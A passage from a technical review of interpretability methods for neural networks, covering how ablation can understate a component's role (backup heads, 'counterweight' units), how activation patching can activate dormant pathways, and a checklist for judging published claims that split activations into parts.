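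To find such backups, Gong and colleagues remove each remaining head twice, once with the main heads in place and once without them. They then rank the heads by how much more damage the removal does when the main heads are gone. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact network. Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head when only the intact network is examined. The method's main limitation is that someone has to identify the main heads first.

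Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, think the apparent backups are already active before the ablation. They reduce a neuron's signal in steps. At a dose λ of 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it no longer distinguishes true statements from false ones, and at −1 it has the value for the opposite answer. The contribution of a later unit to the right answer roughly follows a straight line:

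E(λ) = own + γλ.

If own is 1 and γ is −2, the unit contributes −1 in the intact network and +1 when the dose is 0. The unit has only stopped opposing the neuron, although the change looks like compensation. Ahmad and colleagues call such a unit a counterweight. In four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 68 of the 81 units they tested had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. In GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

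The proportion of counterweights may not be typical, because in the larger models Ahmad and colleagues selected units that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. But the two explanations differ in the intact network, where a dormant backup should contribute nothing and a counterweight should already be opposing the part that is later removed. Under either explanation, the damage from an ablation can understate the removed part's contribution.

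In experiments by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, damaging redundant attention heads did the least harm. If those heads hold copies of the same information, we would expect this result even if the model uses them constantly.

Ahmad and colleagues show that ablating a neuron by setting it to zero or to its average changes its activation by a different amount for each prompt, so results from different types of ablation aren't directly comparable.

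### Patching and dormant pathways

Patching one subspace can make a network compute its answer in a way it normally doesn't. Makelov, Lange and Nanda demonstrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network that copies a number x to its output. Its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and the output is the third unit plus twice the second. Normally only the third unit affects the output, because the first isn't connected to it and the second is dormant, meaning it is always 0.

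Suppose the input is 1 and we patch in values from an input of 5. Patching the third unit gives the correct output, 5. Patching along a direction that mixes the first two units equally also works. It changes the hidden units from 1, 0, 1 to 3, 2, 1, so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The first unit differs between the two inputs, and the patch adds half of that difference to the dormant second unit, which does affect the output. The output alone therefore doesn't distinguish this direction from the third unit.

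The same thing seems to happen in GPT-2. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which learns a subspace by its effect on the output, to find a direction in one layer that seemed to hold the order of the two names. Patching that direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

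Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this last test also rejects sound directions. In the three-unit network, patching the third unit gives an output of 5, but the test reduces this to 1.8, although everyone agrees that the unit carries the number. They regard the effects as facts about how networks spread information over many units, not as illusions. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because patching the direction changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases.

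Wu and colleagues are right that losing most of the effect doesn't prove a direction is misleading. Their last objection is less convincing, because several components contribute to the choice of name, and one could matter without changing the choice by itself. Their criticism of the test doesn't apply to the comparison with the whole layer, which doesn't require splitting the direction in two.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, use that comparison as their general standard. They prove that if we divide a layer's activations into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of patching the parts approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. Patching one part can have a larger effect than patching the whole only if patching the rest has an opposite effect. In the GPT-2 example, the rest of the layer would have to contribute about −55%.

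Distributed alignment search often finds such parts because its usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, patching a learned direction just before the output had three times the effect of patching the whole state. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the search to match the effect of changing the whole input, most of the excess effect disappeared.

But a part can pass this comparison and still be misleading. In the three-unit network, patching the whole layer and patching the misleading direction both give 5, so there is no excess. A whole-layer effect of zero is also ambiguous, because two parts that the network uses may cancel out. The comparison is good for spotting exaggerated effects, but deciding whether the network normally uses a pathway also requires checking which units are active without the patch.

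### A checklist for a published split

1. Look for an intervention on the part, with a prediction made beforehand and a random part of the same size for comparison. If the only evidence is a probe or a number of bits, the split shows what is present.
2. Find out where the part's name comes from. Labels, swaps and data collected under different conditions can support a name, but independence can't.
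3. For a part that is supposed to exclude something, look for a test of leakage with a new predictor, stronger than the one used in training.
4. Check which inputs the researchers used, and whether the split holds when the properties have a different correlation.
5. Look for results by class and by training run, on examples that played no role in choosing the part.
6. If ablating a part did nothing, check whether the researchers also removed it together with other parts that hold the same information.
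7. If patching a part had a large effect, compare it with the effect of patching the whole layer, and check that the activations stayed within their normal range.
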